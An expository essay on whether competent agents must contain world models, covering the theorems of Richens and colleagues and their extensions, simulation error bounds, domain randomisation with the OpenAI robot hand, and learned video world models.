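Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could have up to five outcomes. Their agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps. The researchers tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using simpler goals that offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the average error for some walk lengths and goal depths.

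| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error at first, but going from depth 100 to depth 600 changed almost nothing. By then, nearly all the remaining error was in the agents' own beliefs, so asking them more questions could not remove it. Giving the agents twenty times as much experience cut the error to a fifth.

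Every agent completely failed some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked, and for agents with a low average failure rate, the average error fell with depth at about the rate in the theorem. This suggests that the requirement to do well on every goal is stricter than necessary, at least in a small world.

The researchers built each agent with an explicit model and had it plan with that model, so the experiment shows only that an agent's choices reveal a model it already has. It doesn't test the claim against Brooks. The claim that agents of other designs must also have a model depends on the proof.

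The method would be hard to use on a large world. Even a world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 attempts per goal, an efficient search for the switching point takes about six questions per transition, or 12,000 in total. A building with 10³⁰⁴ states has too many transitions to ask about each one separately.

### Agents that care only about the next step

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can act optimally without a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even when such an agent chooses optimally, its choices do not narrow the range of possible values for any single transition probability.

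Suppose a robot is in a room with two buttons that may light a lamp, and its goal is for the lamp to be on at the next step. If both buttons work equally well, pressing either is the best choice, whether they work 1% of the time or 99%. If the robot always presses the left button, we can infer only that the left button is at least as reliable as the right one. An agent like this may have to know which action is best for each immediate goal, but it doesn't have to know how likely any action is to work.

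The difference comes from combining steps. To choose between one push on a stiff door and seven pushes on another, the robot has to compare a probability with a product of probabilities, which it can't do with only a ranking of the actions.

### Agents that act at random

The original theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and that it sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

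If the robot chooses at random between its light and its horn, we can look at which it chooses more often for each k. This works only if its failure rate is below one half. A robot that tossed a coin every time would pick the better option half the time, so it would achieve at least half of the best possible success without knowing anything about the door.

If its failure rate is below one half, a robot that randomises must choose the better alternative more often than not whenever the gap between the two is large. Its switching point is less precise than that of a robot that doesn't randomise. For 50 pushes and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the error rises from 0.075 to 0.12 if p is 0.5, and from 0.015 to 0.049 if p is 0.01. Randomising can therefore hide some of what an agent knows, and it lets the agent achieve the same failure rate while knowing somewhat less.

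Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. His goals have only two alternatives, a run of successes and a run of failures, much like the goals in the experiment. By contrast, the formal version of "at most 25 successes in 50 pushes" lists every acceptable order of successes and failures as a separate alternative. Together, the two halves of the choice contain 2⁵⁰ sequences, or about a thousand trillion.

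Suppose again that p is 0.3. An ideal robot would rather bet on three failed pushes in a row (0.7³ = 0.343) than on one success, but would choose one success over four failures in a row (0.7⁴ = 0.240). We can calculate from those two choices that p lies between about 0.276 and 0.318. For an ideal agent, the error in this kind of estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to log n ÷ n, faster than the 1 ÷ √n of the original bound.

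### Competence without being able to see

The extension to partial observability is harder to believe. Cifuentes proves that his result for random policies holds with the same error bound however little the agent observes, even if all states look the same to it.

Suppose someone leaves the cap on the robot's lens, so that every image is black, and asks it to choose between at most k and more than k successes in 50 pushes. After its opening signal, the robot can act at random. In a finite building where every room is reachable, it will eventually push the stiff door in room 12 50 times. Each push works with probability p, just as it would for a robot that could see. No policy can do better, because the route to room 12 has no effect on the door. Only the opening signal matters, so the robot has to know which alternative is more likely.

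The proof depends on the goals being about the real states, so the robot can achieve a goal without realising it. It also depends on there being no time limit. In a building of 1,000 rooms with ten possible actions, a robot that spent equal time in every room would push the right door about once in 10,000 steps. Fifty pushes would take about 500,000 steps, or nearly a year at one step a minute. Cifuentes notes that if slow success counted for less, moving at random might no longer be the best policy and the theorem might fail.

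The result doesn't mean that a robot with a covered lens could learn p. Compare two buildings, one where the door opens 10% of the time and one where it opens 90%. This robot can't tell them apart, so it must give the same initial signal in both, or choose at random with the same odds. But at k = 25, the light is practically certain to lead to success in the first building and to failure in the second. No policy can have a failure rate clearly below one half in both. The robot could be competent in one of them only by luck, or if a designer had built in roughly the right probability.

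Cifuentes adds that the conclusion changes if goals are about observations. When every image is black, the robot always achieves "eventually see a black image" and always fails at "eventually see room 13", whatever it does, so the best policy requires no knowledge of the building. More generally, a policy achieves any goal about observations equally often in two observationally equivalent worlds, so an agent can be competent at such goals without knowing which of the two it is in. He leaves open which probabilities an agent would have to know when it has only a partial view.

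### Competence in pieces

A real agent is unlikely to do equally well on every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the big world hypothesis and argue that an agent much smaller than its environment will know some parts well and others badly. They propose checking its knowledge one transition at a time.

They first try to prove that, whatever failure rate below 100% we pick, an imperfect agent will fail at least that often on some deep enough goal. Suppose the robot succeeds at a task 95% as often as the best policy. If the goal is to do the task 45 times, returning to the starting point each time, its relative success rate falls to 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. With more repetitions, it gets as close to zero as we like.

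This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which fixes the depth in advance, because an agent that kept its failure rate below some fixed level at every depth would need an exact model.

Lu and colleagues restate the result for "any non-optimal agent", but their proof covers only agents that never act at random and whose choices depend on the current state and goal, not on memory. An agent with memory might improve with repetition, and then its losses would not simply multiply. The proof also assumes that the agent is no better at the task when its goal is to do it 45 times than when its goal is to do it once. This seems reasonable but could be false, because the agent's behavior can depend on its goal.

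To check a single transition, Lu and colleagues ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in a number of attempts, N. The larger number is more likely when

p > (r + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

so the agent's choices locate p on a scale with N + 1 divisions. With ten pushes and a p of 0.3, an ideal robot prefers the larger number until r reaches 3. This places p between 3/11 and 4/11, and the method takes the midpoint, about 0.318.

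For transitions that pass the check, they prove an error bound of

1 ÷ (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) ÷ (1 − 2δ)

where δ must be below one half. The table compares the three bounds for 50 attempts (depth 101) and a failure rate of 0.1.

| True probability | Richens and colleagues | Cifuentes, random policy | Lu and colleagues, certified transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.12 | 0.044 |
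| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.049 | 0.013 |

The newer bound is tighter here, but its last term doesn't shrink as the number of attempts grows. If p is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the original bound is tighter after about 240 attempts. The paper's comparison seems to put the number of attempts into the original formula where the depth belongs. The depth is about twice the number of attempts, so this makes the original bound look about 1.4 times looser than it is.

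### A check that needs the answer

The certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input. It computes the range of probabilities consistent with the agent's choices and the permitted failure rate, and certifies the transition if the true probability falls inside that range.

An examiner who uses it therefore learns about the agent rather than the world. Lu and colleagues defend this by saying that a simulator, recorded data or targeted measurements can often supply the probability, or a good estimate of it, and they hope to remove the requirement in later work. An engineer who knows how a door behaves can use the method to test whether a robot has learned this, but the method can't help with a door that nobody has measured.

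In experiments on a world with 20 states, certified transitions had much smaller errors than the rest. This was largely bound to happen, because the algorithm took the true values as input and used them to reject transitions where the agent's choices were too far off.

The agents had learned from random walks of 4,000 steps. With 100 attempts, 29.2% of the tested transitions passed when the permitted failure rate was 0.1, but only 7.3% passed when it was 0.01. Even in such a small world, the agents knew most transitions less accurately than the test required.

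Passing the test doesn't prove that the agent can achieve the goals, because the algorithm uses only the agent's first action. A robot that always chose the right signal and then stood still would pass without achieving any of the goals. The certificate is evidence of what the agent knows about one transition, but showing that the agent can act on that knowledge requires a separate test.

Lu and colleagues ran one such test in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. This supports using certificates to choose which tasks to give an agent, though the test covered only two tasks.

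They also argue that an incompetent agent's behaviour alone can't reveal what its world is like. A robot that never uses a working door behaves just as a competent robot would if the door were broken, so someone who assumed the robot was competent would wrongly infer that the door was broken.

### What an agent cannot learn limits how general it can be

The theorems assume that an agent is already competent and derive what it must know. They don't show that anyone could build such an agent or that it could acquire this knowledge, so they are compatible with the argument from bounded observation. Together, the theorems and that argument imply that an agent will do badly on some goals if it can't learn the probabilities those goals depend on.

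Suppose, for example, that the robot's goal is to turn left if the lamp in the sealed room is on and right if it is off. A robot that knew the lamp's state would always succeed. But if nothing outside the room depends on the lamp, the robot must behave the same way whether the lamp is on or off, so the best success rate it can guarantee in both cases is one half, which it gets by tossing a coin.

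Richens and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about AI. They say training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. If such a model can't feasibly be learned in advance, they expect that an agent will have to keep learning while it acts, at the pace its surroundings allow.

The theorems require an agent to have the right probability for each transition, but it doesn't need to have seen that transition, so this limit is less severe than it would otherwise be. If every lamp switch in the building is equally reliable and affects only its own lamp, the robot can learn one number and one rule from a few rooms and apply them to all 10³⁰⁴ states. If each switch has its own unrelated reliability, the robot has to test each one. For a switch that works half the time, it takes about 44 tries to estimate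 the reliability with a typical error of 0.075. At one try a minute, testing the switches in the 400 open rooms this way would take about 12 days.

The limit also depends on which goals the agent must be able to achieve. In the theorems, a general agent is one that is competent at every goal of a given depth, including bets on whether a door will open exactly 25 times in 50. An owner who wants lamps inspected will never set most of those goals. Lu and colleagues observe that success at a long web task often depends on a few steps, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product and submitting a form. An agent could know those steps accurately, have a false model of much else, and still do everything its users ask.

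Knowledge gained for one set of goals can also serve others. For each transition, the original proof uses only about n of the goals of depth n. Richens and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why AI systems sometimes acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. An agent that has learned a fairly small set of tasks well enough may already contain the information it needs for many others. It would still have to plan well enough to use that information, and a change to the building could make the information wrong.

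## How far does training in a hand-built simulator carry over to the world?

If a building is too dangerous or too slow for a robot to learn in, an engineer can write a program that imitates it, and the robot can practise in the program. How much the robot gains depends on how closely the program matches the building. A program can match a board game like Go exactly, because the rules determine what every move does. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, with no observations from outside the program. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

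Training can still run out of computing time before it covers every situation the simulator can produce. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won over 97% of its games by steering KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged. Those positions can arise under the rules of Go, so better-directed practice could have covered them.

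In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) count Go, Atari games and StarCraft among the problems that have a good simulator. They contrast these with robotics and healthcare, where trying things out is costly and risky and nobody can write down all the rules.

A hand-built simulator can fall short of the world in two ways. Its dynamics can be wrong, meaning that an action leads to the wrong outcome, or to the right one with the wrong probability. For example, a simulated floor may grip a robot's wheels better than the real one does. The simulator can also leave out situations that occur in the world. It may model dry floors perfectly but contain no wet ones. Both problems also affect what the robot observes. For example, a simulated camera may lack the glare of a real one.

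*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the world, from the sim-to-real gap, which is the performance a policy loses when it moves from the simulator to the world. The sim-to-real gap can be small even if the simulator is crude, because a policy may not depend on the details that the simulator gets wrong. But a small gap doesn't make a policy good, since a policy that never moves the robot off its charger would do equally badly in both environments.

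### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma bounds how much a policy's performance in a simulator can differ from its performance in the world. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in their 2002 work on exploration. It assumes that the agent sees the state and that the simulator's probabilities are nearly right in every state.

Suppose the robot can earn up to 1 point a minute, and each minute's points count 1% less than the previous minute's. Its total is then at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. To measure the simulator's transition error, we pick a state and an action, then add up the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of each possible next state. If a move succeeds 90% of the time in the world and 90.5% in the simulator, the differences are 0.005 for success and 0.005 for failure, so the error is 0.01. Half of that, 0.005, is the probability that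 the simulator wrongly shifts from failure to success.

Let D be the largest possible difference between what a policy earns in the simulator and what it earns in the world, starting from any state. At the first step, the simulator misplaces at most 0.005 of the probability. The best and worst futures differ by at most 100 points, so this costs at most 0.5, or 0.495 after one step's discount. From the next state onwards the difference is again at most D, which is also discounted. So

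D ≤ 0.495 + 0.99D

which gives D ≤ 49.5. An error of half a percentage point in each step's probabilities could therefore account for almost half of the scale. In general, if ε is the transition error, η the largest error in the rewards and β the discount, the lemma is

D ≤ η ÷ (1 − β) + βε ÷ (2(1 − β)²)

The squared term makes errors in the dynamics much more serious than errors in the rewards when the agent looks far ahead.

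Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the lemma overstates the damage. It charges for a fresh 0.5% of misplaced probability at every step, which comes to 100% after 200 steps and keeps rising. But probability that is already in the wrong place can't be misplaced again. At least 99.5% of what the two distributions had in common survives each step, so after 200 steps they still share at least 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Following the shared part gives a smaller bound:

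D ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − β) − (1 − η) ÷ (1 − β(1 − ε ÷ 2))

With correct rewards and a transition error of 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Discount | Most the robot can earn | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

In the last row the original bound is about five times the length of the scale, so it tells us nothing.

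Nobody can improve on the newer bound without further assumptions, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose a robot earns 1 point a minute while it patrols, and each minute it has a 0.5% chance of falling down a stairwell, after which it earns nothing. The simulator leaves out this risk. The patrol is worth 100 points in the simulator and 66.9 in the world, and the difference of 33.1 equals the bound.

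These bounds compare a single policy's score in the simulator with its score in the world. A robot that trains in the simulator also chooses its policy there, and it can lose up to twice the bound by choosing wrongly. The simulated score may be 33.1 points too high for the policy it chooses and 33.1 points too low for the best one, so in the world the robot could score as much as 66.2 points less than it would have with the best policy.

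### Why practice differs from the worst case

Leaving the fall out of the simulator causes an error of 33.1 points because the robot can never get out of the stairwell. If it could climb out, with a 10% chance of success each minute, the patrol would be worth 95.7 points in the world and the error would be 4.3 points, even though the simulator's probabilities would be just as wrong. Many robots can sense a small slip and correct their course, so an error at one step does not ruin every later step.

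The lemma also uses the largest error in any state, including states the policy never enters. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version for models learned from data. This version has one term for the model's error and another for how far the agent's policy departs from the policy that collected the data. An agent that stays close to the data-collecting policy is therefore less exposed to its model's errors elsewhere.

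Where a simulator is accurate can matter more than how accurate it is overall. Aljalbout and colleagues report experiments in which models that were most accurate near high-reward behaviour led to better control than models with uniform accuracy. In other work they review, a controller did better when its designers tuned the simulator's physical settings for performance than when they used the most likely values. For example, a wrong friction value can help if it makes a robot brake early.

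A simulator's errors can also do more harm to a trained policy than to one chosen at random, because training searches for high scores and some of the highest may come from those errors. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) mentions simulated robots that learned to take shortcuts through space that a real robot couldn't cross. It also cites a finding that a less realistic simulator can produce better navigation in the world. One possible reason is that a cruder simulator has fewer details to exploit.

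Engineers who use a simulator to compare policies mainly need it to rank them correctly. Abhishek Kadian and colleagues proposed measuring this with the correlation between simulated and real scores across policies. If the correlation is near 1, a policy that improves in the simulator will probably improve in the world too, but if it is near 0, engineers must test every change on a physical robot.

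### Correct rules but too few situations

An agent can fail in situations its simulator left out, even when the simulator's dynamics are exactly right. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) isolated this problem with Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Each game has the same rules in training and testing, and only the levels differ.

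OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 game levels and tested them on levels they had never played. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much better on their own levels than on new ones. Agents began to cope with new levels once they had trained on 500 to 1,000, though in some games it took as many as 10,000 to close the gap. The improvement came from the variety of practice, since every agent got the same 200 million steps, an average of 2 million per level for an agent with 100 levels and 2,000 for one with 100,000.

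In many of the games, agents given more training levels eventually scored higher on those levels as well. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that easier levels prepared the agents for harder ones. An agent can memorise a solution to each of 100 levels, but with 100,000 it gains more from a skill that works on many of them.

In another test, the agents played the levels in a fixed order and started again from the first after any failure. They became competent at the first several levels and rarely got beyond the 20th. When the levels came in random order, the agents lost most of that competence. An engineer who watched only the training scores would have thought the agents were learning to play.

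Designers can make an agent's practice more varied without adding levels at random. Jiang developed a method that replays the levels from which the agent seems to have most left to learn. Used alone, it significantly reduced the gap between the agent's performance on training levels and on new ones in 7 of the 16 games, and in 10 when he combined it with another technique. His later methods also generate new levels at the edge of the agent's ability. They search the space of possible levels more efficiently, but a designer still has to define that space.

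### Treating the world as one more variation

Varying the physics of a simulator can help a policy generalise, just as varying the levels did in Procgen. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new values for properties such as friction, weight, lighting and sensor noise at the start of each practice run. An engineer who doesn't know how slippery a real floor is can train the robot on thousands of simulated floors, from ice to rubber. If a policy copes with all these variations, the real world may be just one more variation for it.

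The corridor looks the same to the robot whatever the floor's friction, so the friction is part of a hidden state. Chen and colleagues describe training of this kind as a special POMDP, in which the agent starts in one of several environments, chosen at random, and has to act without knowing which. The best policy then usually depends on past observations and actions, even if the agent can see everything except which environment it is in.

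Training a robot in two kinds of building prepares it for either only if it can find out which kind it is in and remember. Suppose the two kinds are equally common in the simulator and look the same, but all the door handles turn clockwise in one and anticlockwise in the other. A wrong turn wastes a minute. A robot that can remember its first door wastes half a minute in total on average, however many doors follow. A robot without memory does best to choose a direction at random at each attempt, because a fixed direction would leave it stuck forever in one of the buildings. It wastes an average of one minute per door, or 1,000 minutes over 1,000 doors.

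Chen and colleagues measure a policy's shortfall, which is the difference between what it earns in the world and what the best policy for the world would earn. They assume that the world is one of the simulated environments, that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, and that training finds the policy with the best average score across the simulations. They then prove results for a finite number of simulated environments:

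- If every two environments differ clearly in at least one state and action, the total shortfall grows only with the cube of the logarithm of the number of steps.
- Without that condition, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

In the second case, 100 times as many steps produce ten times the total loss, so the average loss per step falls to a tenth. No policy can avoid square-root growth in general.

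For the central step of the proof, suppose there are ten environments, one of which matches the world, and a careful policy that first works out which one it is in and then acts accordingly. In each environment, this policy scores at most 5 points below the best policy for that environment, so its shortfalls total at most 50. Training picks the policy with the best average score, so that policy's shortfalls also total at most 50. No shortfall can be negative, because no policy beats the best one for its environment, so the trained policy's shortfall in the environment that matches the world is at most 50. This holds even if nobody knows which environment that is, but the guarantee weakens as the number of environments grows.

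The assumptions exclude some of the hardest cases, such as environments with traps, where the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of steps because the robot may make an irreversible mistake before it has identified its surroundings. If the friction can take any value in a range, the simulator will never draw exactly the real one. In that case, Chen and colleagues require a reasonable chance of drawing an environment close to the real one, and their bound is inversely proportional to that chance.

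If a simulator has many settings, the chance that a random draw is close to the correct values can be tiny. If 20 independent settings must each fall in the correct tenth of their range, only one draw in 10²⁰ will be close. Jiang similarly objects that when designers randomise over a large space, they have to choose the probabilities somewhat arbitrarily, and that as the space grows, the simulator becomes less likely to produce environments that would teach the agent something. In practice, many settings affect performance only slightly, and a policy may work at values far from those it was trained on, so the bound can be far too pessimistic.

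### A robot hand with a Rubik's cube

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the best-known tests of domain randomisation. The OpenAI team trained a neural network entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered robot hand. An ordinary program chose which faces to turn, so the network had to learn only how to handle the cube. It received the positions of the cube and fingertips from cameras and a motion-tracking system.

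They used automatic domain randomisation instead of choosing the ranges by hand. Training began in one simulator that engineers had calibrated to the real hand, so every range had zero width. From time to time the algorithm set one property, such as friction, to one end of its current range and drew the others at random. It widened the range at that end if the hand did well enough over a number of trials, and narrowed it if the hand did badly. Starting with wide ranges also worked in their tests, but the wider the ranges were, the slower the hand learned.

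Akkaya and colleagues measured the effect on an easier task, turning a block to a series of requested positions. A trial ended after 50 successes, a dropped block or too long a delay. They tested each policy in 500 simulated trials and ten on the real hand. The first row of the table shows a policy trained with ranges chosen by people, and the other rows show policies trained with automatic randomisation over progressively wider ranges.

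| Ranges in training | Average successes, simulated | Average successes, real | Median successes, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, extra large | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The policies in the first and fourth rows trained for the same time with the same settings. Their simulated scores were almost equal, but the policy with automatic ranges had about five times as many successes on the real hand. The correlation between simulated and real averages over all six policies is about 0.67. Simulated scores could be used to identify a weak policy, but they were a poor guide to how well a strong one would do on the real hand.

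The rise from the second row to the last is weaker evidence for wide ranges than it looks, because the policies with wider ranges also trained for longer, and the last two used more computing power. The averages are also imprecise, since each policy had only ten real trials, and the highest average has a standard error of 6.4.

The camera system allows a cleaner comparison between a version that learned from simulated images with random lighting, colours and camera angles, and one that learned from images without this variation.

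| Average error | With randomisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cube's orientation, simulated images | 6.5° | 4.0° |
| Cube's orientation, real images | 7.8° | 128.8° |
| Cube's position, simulated images | 2.6 mm | 3.0 mm |
| Cube's position, real images | 6.5 mm | 69.4 mm |

Random guessing would give an average orientation error of about 126°. The version without randomisation estimated simulated orientations more accurately than the other version, but it had learned nothing useful about real ones.

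OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports that, after the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice in simulation, the hand solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 face rotations and 20% of those that needed 26, the hardest case. If each rotation succeeds or fails independently, those rates correspond to completing about 97% and 94% of individual rotations. The hand was therefore fairly reliable at each step but often failed somewhere in a long series.

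The policy was a recurrent network, so it could remember earlier steps. Akkaya and colleagues think it learned to adapt to each hand and cube as it went along, and they found signs of this in its behaviour. They reason that if the range of environments is wide enough, a network of limited size can't memorise a separate solution for each one, so it has to learn to adjust.

### A factor that nobody varied

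Suppose engineers train the inspection robot in millions of simulated buildings. They vary the floor, the lighting, the robot's weight and the noise in its camera, but every door and wall is opaque. In a real building, the robot then reaches a closed glass door. Its camera shows a clear corridor and its wheels are turning, but it isn't moving. In the simulator, only a slippery floor produced those observations, and the right response was to keep driving gently until the wheels gripped, so the robot keeps driving gently into the glass.

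More practice or better memory would not help. An ideal reasoner that knew only the simulated buildings would become more and more certain that the floor was slippery, because it would give a glass door zero probability from the start. Chen and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply either, since none of the simulated buildings matches the real one.

Some omissions do no harm, because the missing factor acts like one that the simulator varies. OpenAI reports that the hand could cope with being prodded by a stuffed giraffe, which had never happened in training. But the training included disturbances from randomly generated neural networks, which Akkaya and colleagues added to stand in for physical effects they had not modelled. A push from a toy may have affected the fingers in much the same way as those disturbances. Similarly, a weak battery might make the inspection robot behave as if it were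 carrying extra weight, which it did in training. But no combination of weight, friction and lighting would look like a pane of glass, so leaving glass out of the simulator could still do harm.

A simulator can also go out of date. Akkaya and colleagues retested a policy from their earlier work after changing both the hand and the simulation. Its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0 on the real hand, but only from 43.4 to 33.8 in the simulator. They think these changes probably caused the drop. Engineers had tuned the policy's original ranges to the equipment they had at the time.

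### Practising with the hidden state in view

One clear advantage of a simulator over the world is that it contains the full state of its environment. Designers can use that state to make learning easier, much as the lamp on the combination lock did. The robot won't have the full state once it leaves the simulator, so designers need a way to transfer what was learned with it.

One approach is to give the simulator's exact state only to a part of the system that the robot won't need after training. Akkaya and colleagues trained two networks together. The policy network received noisy estimates of the fingertips and the cube, like those it would get from real sensors. The value network, which estimated how much reward was still to come, also received the exact positions and velocities of everything in the simulation, 338 numbers in all. The team used its estimates to train the policy but did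 not use the value network on the real hand.

Another approach trains two policies. The teacher learns with access to the full state, and the student then learns to choose the same actions from sensor readings alone. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that learned to walk partly in this way. In a related method, rapid motor adaptation, the policy first trains with a summary of hidden properties of the simulated surroundings, and the robot later infers that summary itself.

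Imitation works if the student can infer the teacher's actions from its own history. A teacher that receives the floor's slipperiness as an input will slow down on ice, and a student without that input can learn to slow down after its wheels have slipped once or twice. Akkaya and colleagues found that imitation worked surprisingly well for moving their policy into a network of a new design. In that case, both networks had to do the same job on the robot, and the old one had no information that was hidden from the new one.

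Training a student to copy a teacher fails if the teacher's choice depends on something the student cannot know at that point. Suppose a breaker has tripped in one of two rooms, one ten minutes' walk to the left of a junction and the other ten minutes to the right. A panel near the junction shows which room it is, and reading it adds one minute to the trip. The teacher can read the answer from the simulator's state, so it always walks straight to the correct room and never visits the panel. A student that copies it will go left half the time and right half the time. If it chooses the wrong room, it has to come back and walk to the other one.

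| Policy | Average time to reach the breaker |
|---|---|
| Teacher, with the full state | 10 minutes |
| Student that copies the teacher | 20 minutes |
| Best policy for a robot with sensors | 11 minutes |

The student can't match the teacher's 10 minutes, but it could finish in 11 if it learned to look at the panel. It doesn't learn this because the teacher doesn't need to look at the panel, and so never demonstrates the student's most useful action. A bigger student network or more demonstrations would not change this. The student needs a reward for reaching the breaker quickly by any means, so that visiting the panel increases its reward.

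The humanoid robot's training combined the two, giving the student credit both for agreeing with the teacher and for succeeding at the task. An earlier block-picking project had also done this, but with a fixed balance between the two goals, while the humanoid project changed the balance on a schedule. In the breaker example, a designer would have to reduce the weight on imitation enough for the student to leave the teacher's route.

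### Robots trained in simulation today

By 2025, training in simulation had produced four-legged robots that cross rough ground and drones that beat human champions in races. Aljalbout and colleagues credit much of this to simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. They expect more difficulty with contact between objects, materials that bend, and realistic images. A racing drone normally touches nothing, but a hand gripping a soft object depends on friction and deformation, which simulators simplify to save computing time.

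Much of the remaining error comes from the robot itself. When a motor draws a large current, the battery's voltage drops and the motor delivers less force than the simulator predicts. How far the voltage drops depends on the battery's age and temperature. Gears also wear. Manufacturers build filters and safety limits into motor controllers without giving engineers access to them. Simulated sensors often have random noise of a fixed size, while a real depth camera's noise depends on the surface it is pointed at and how far away that surface is.

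Engineers can avoid some of these problems without a better simulator. A robot that moves slowly is less sensitive to delays and to errors in the physics. Depth readings are usually easier to simulate convincingly than colour images. Running the same control software in the simulator and on the robot removes a source of differences unrelated to physics. Each choice has a drawback, though, and a robot slow enough for its training to transfer safely may be too slow for its job.

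Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe ends with a test in the real environment, after which engineers adjust the simulator and train again. Some engineers also train a network to predict the simulator's errors, or mix real data with simulated practice. All of these methods need observations of the real world. A simulator lets a robot practise far more than it could in reality, but its designers build it from what they know and have measured.

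Checks on a simulator also depend on observation. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one in which engineers record the commands that a real robot carried out, give the same commands to the simulated robot, and measure how far the two paths diverge. This finds errors with little effort, but only where the real robot has been. If the inspection robot recorded only in the 400 open rooms, a perfect match would not show whether the simulator was right about the floors in the 600 locked ones.

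## Can a learned world model show an agent what it has not observed?

Engineers can write a simulator only for things they understand well enough to describe. For the rest, such as how a towel folds, they can train a neural network on recordings to imitate the world. Some of these learned world models generate video that is hard to tell from a real recording. Such a model could show the inspection robot a sharp picture of a locked room that no camera has entered, but the picture might look nothing like the actual room.

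### Learning to predict the next observation

The network predicts the next observation from a recorded history and the action that followed it. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between the prediction and the recorded observation. Zhu explains that some models predict the observation itself, such as an image, while others compress each observation into a shorter code and predict the next code.

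An agent can plan with such a model by trying several sequences of actions in it. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. It can also train a policy inside the model by trial and error, then use the policy without running the model.

Most of the world's video comes without a record of anyone's actions. A model can learn from it how scenes usually continue, but the causal hierarchy theorem shows that observation alone generally doesn't determine the effects of actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether passive video is enough or a model also needs data from interaction.

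### What a model can add to its data

Suppose the inspection robot has always driven from its charger to room 390 along the main corridor, which takes 14 minutes. On other errands it has recorded the stretches from the charger to the service lift (2 minutes), from the lift to the east corridor (3 minutes) and from there to room 390 (4 minutes). Using its world model, the robot joins these stretches into a 9-minute route that it has never driven as a whole. The route and its duration already followed from the recordings, but the robot had not worked them out.

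Suppose the robot has the model continue the video through the locked door of room 617. Of the 400 lamps in the robot's recordings, 280 were on, so about 700 of 1,000 generated videos show a lit lamp. These videos add no evidence about room 617 beyond the 400 recorded lamps. If the robot mistakenly counted them as 1,000 more observations, the standard error of its estimate for the share of lit lamps would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 1.2.

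Information theory states this limit as the data processing inequality. Let W be the facts about the world, D the model's data together with its designers' assumptions, and Y anything the model generates. If the world can influence Y only through D, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; D)

so the output can't carry more information about the world than the data and assumptions did. The inequality treats computation as free. It gives the robot no credit for finding the 9-minute route, although the route saves it five minutes on every trip.

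The data can come from other people's observations, as the caretaker's log does. The robot could learn a lot about what usually lies behind a door like room 617's from a model trained on video from a million other buildings, if the network generalised well.

### How errors build up

A model that imagines a long sequence uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Suppose every prediction adds a new error of 1 mm, and each step multiplies the error already present by g. After n steps, the total error in millimetres is

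(gⁿ − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

or simply n if g is 1.

| What a step does to existing errors | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them by 10%, like a ball settling in a bowl | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |
| Leaves them unchanged | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| Enlarges them by 10%, like a pencil falling from its tip | 16 mm | 1.2 m | 138 m |

The same model could therefore be useful for 100 steps in one situation and for barely 20 in another.

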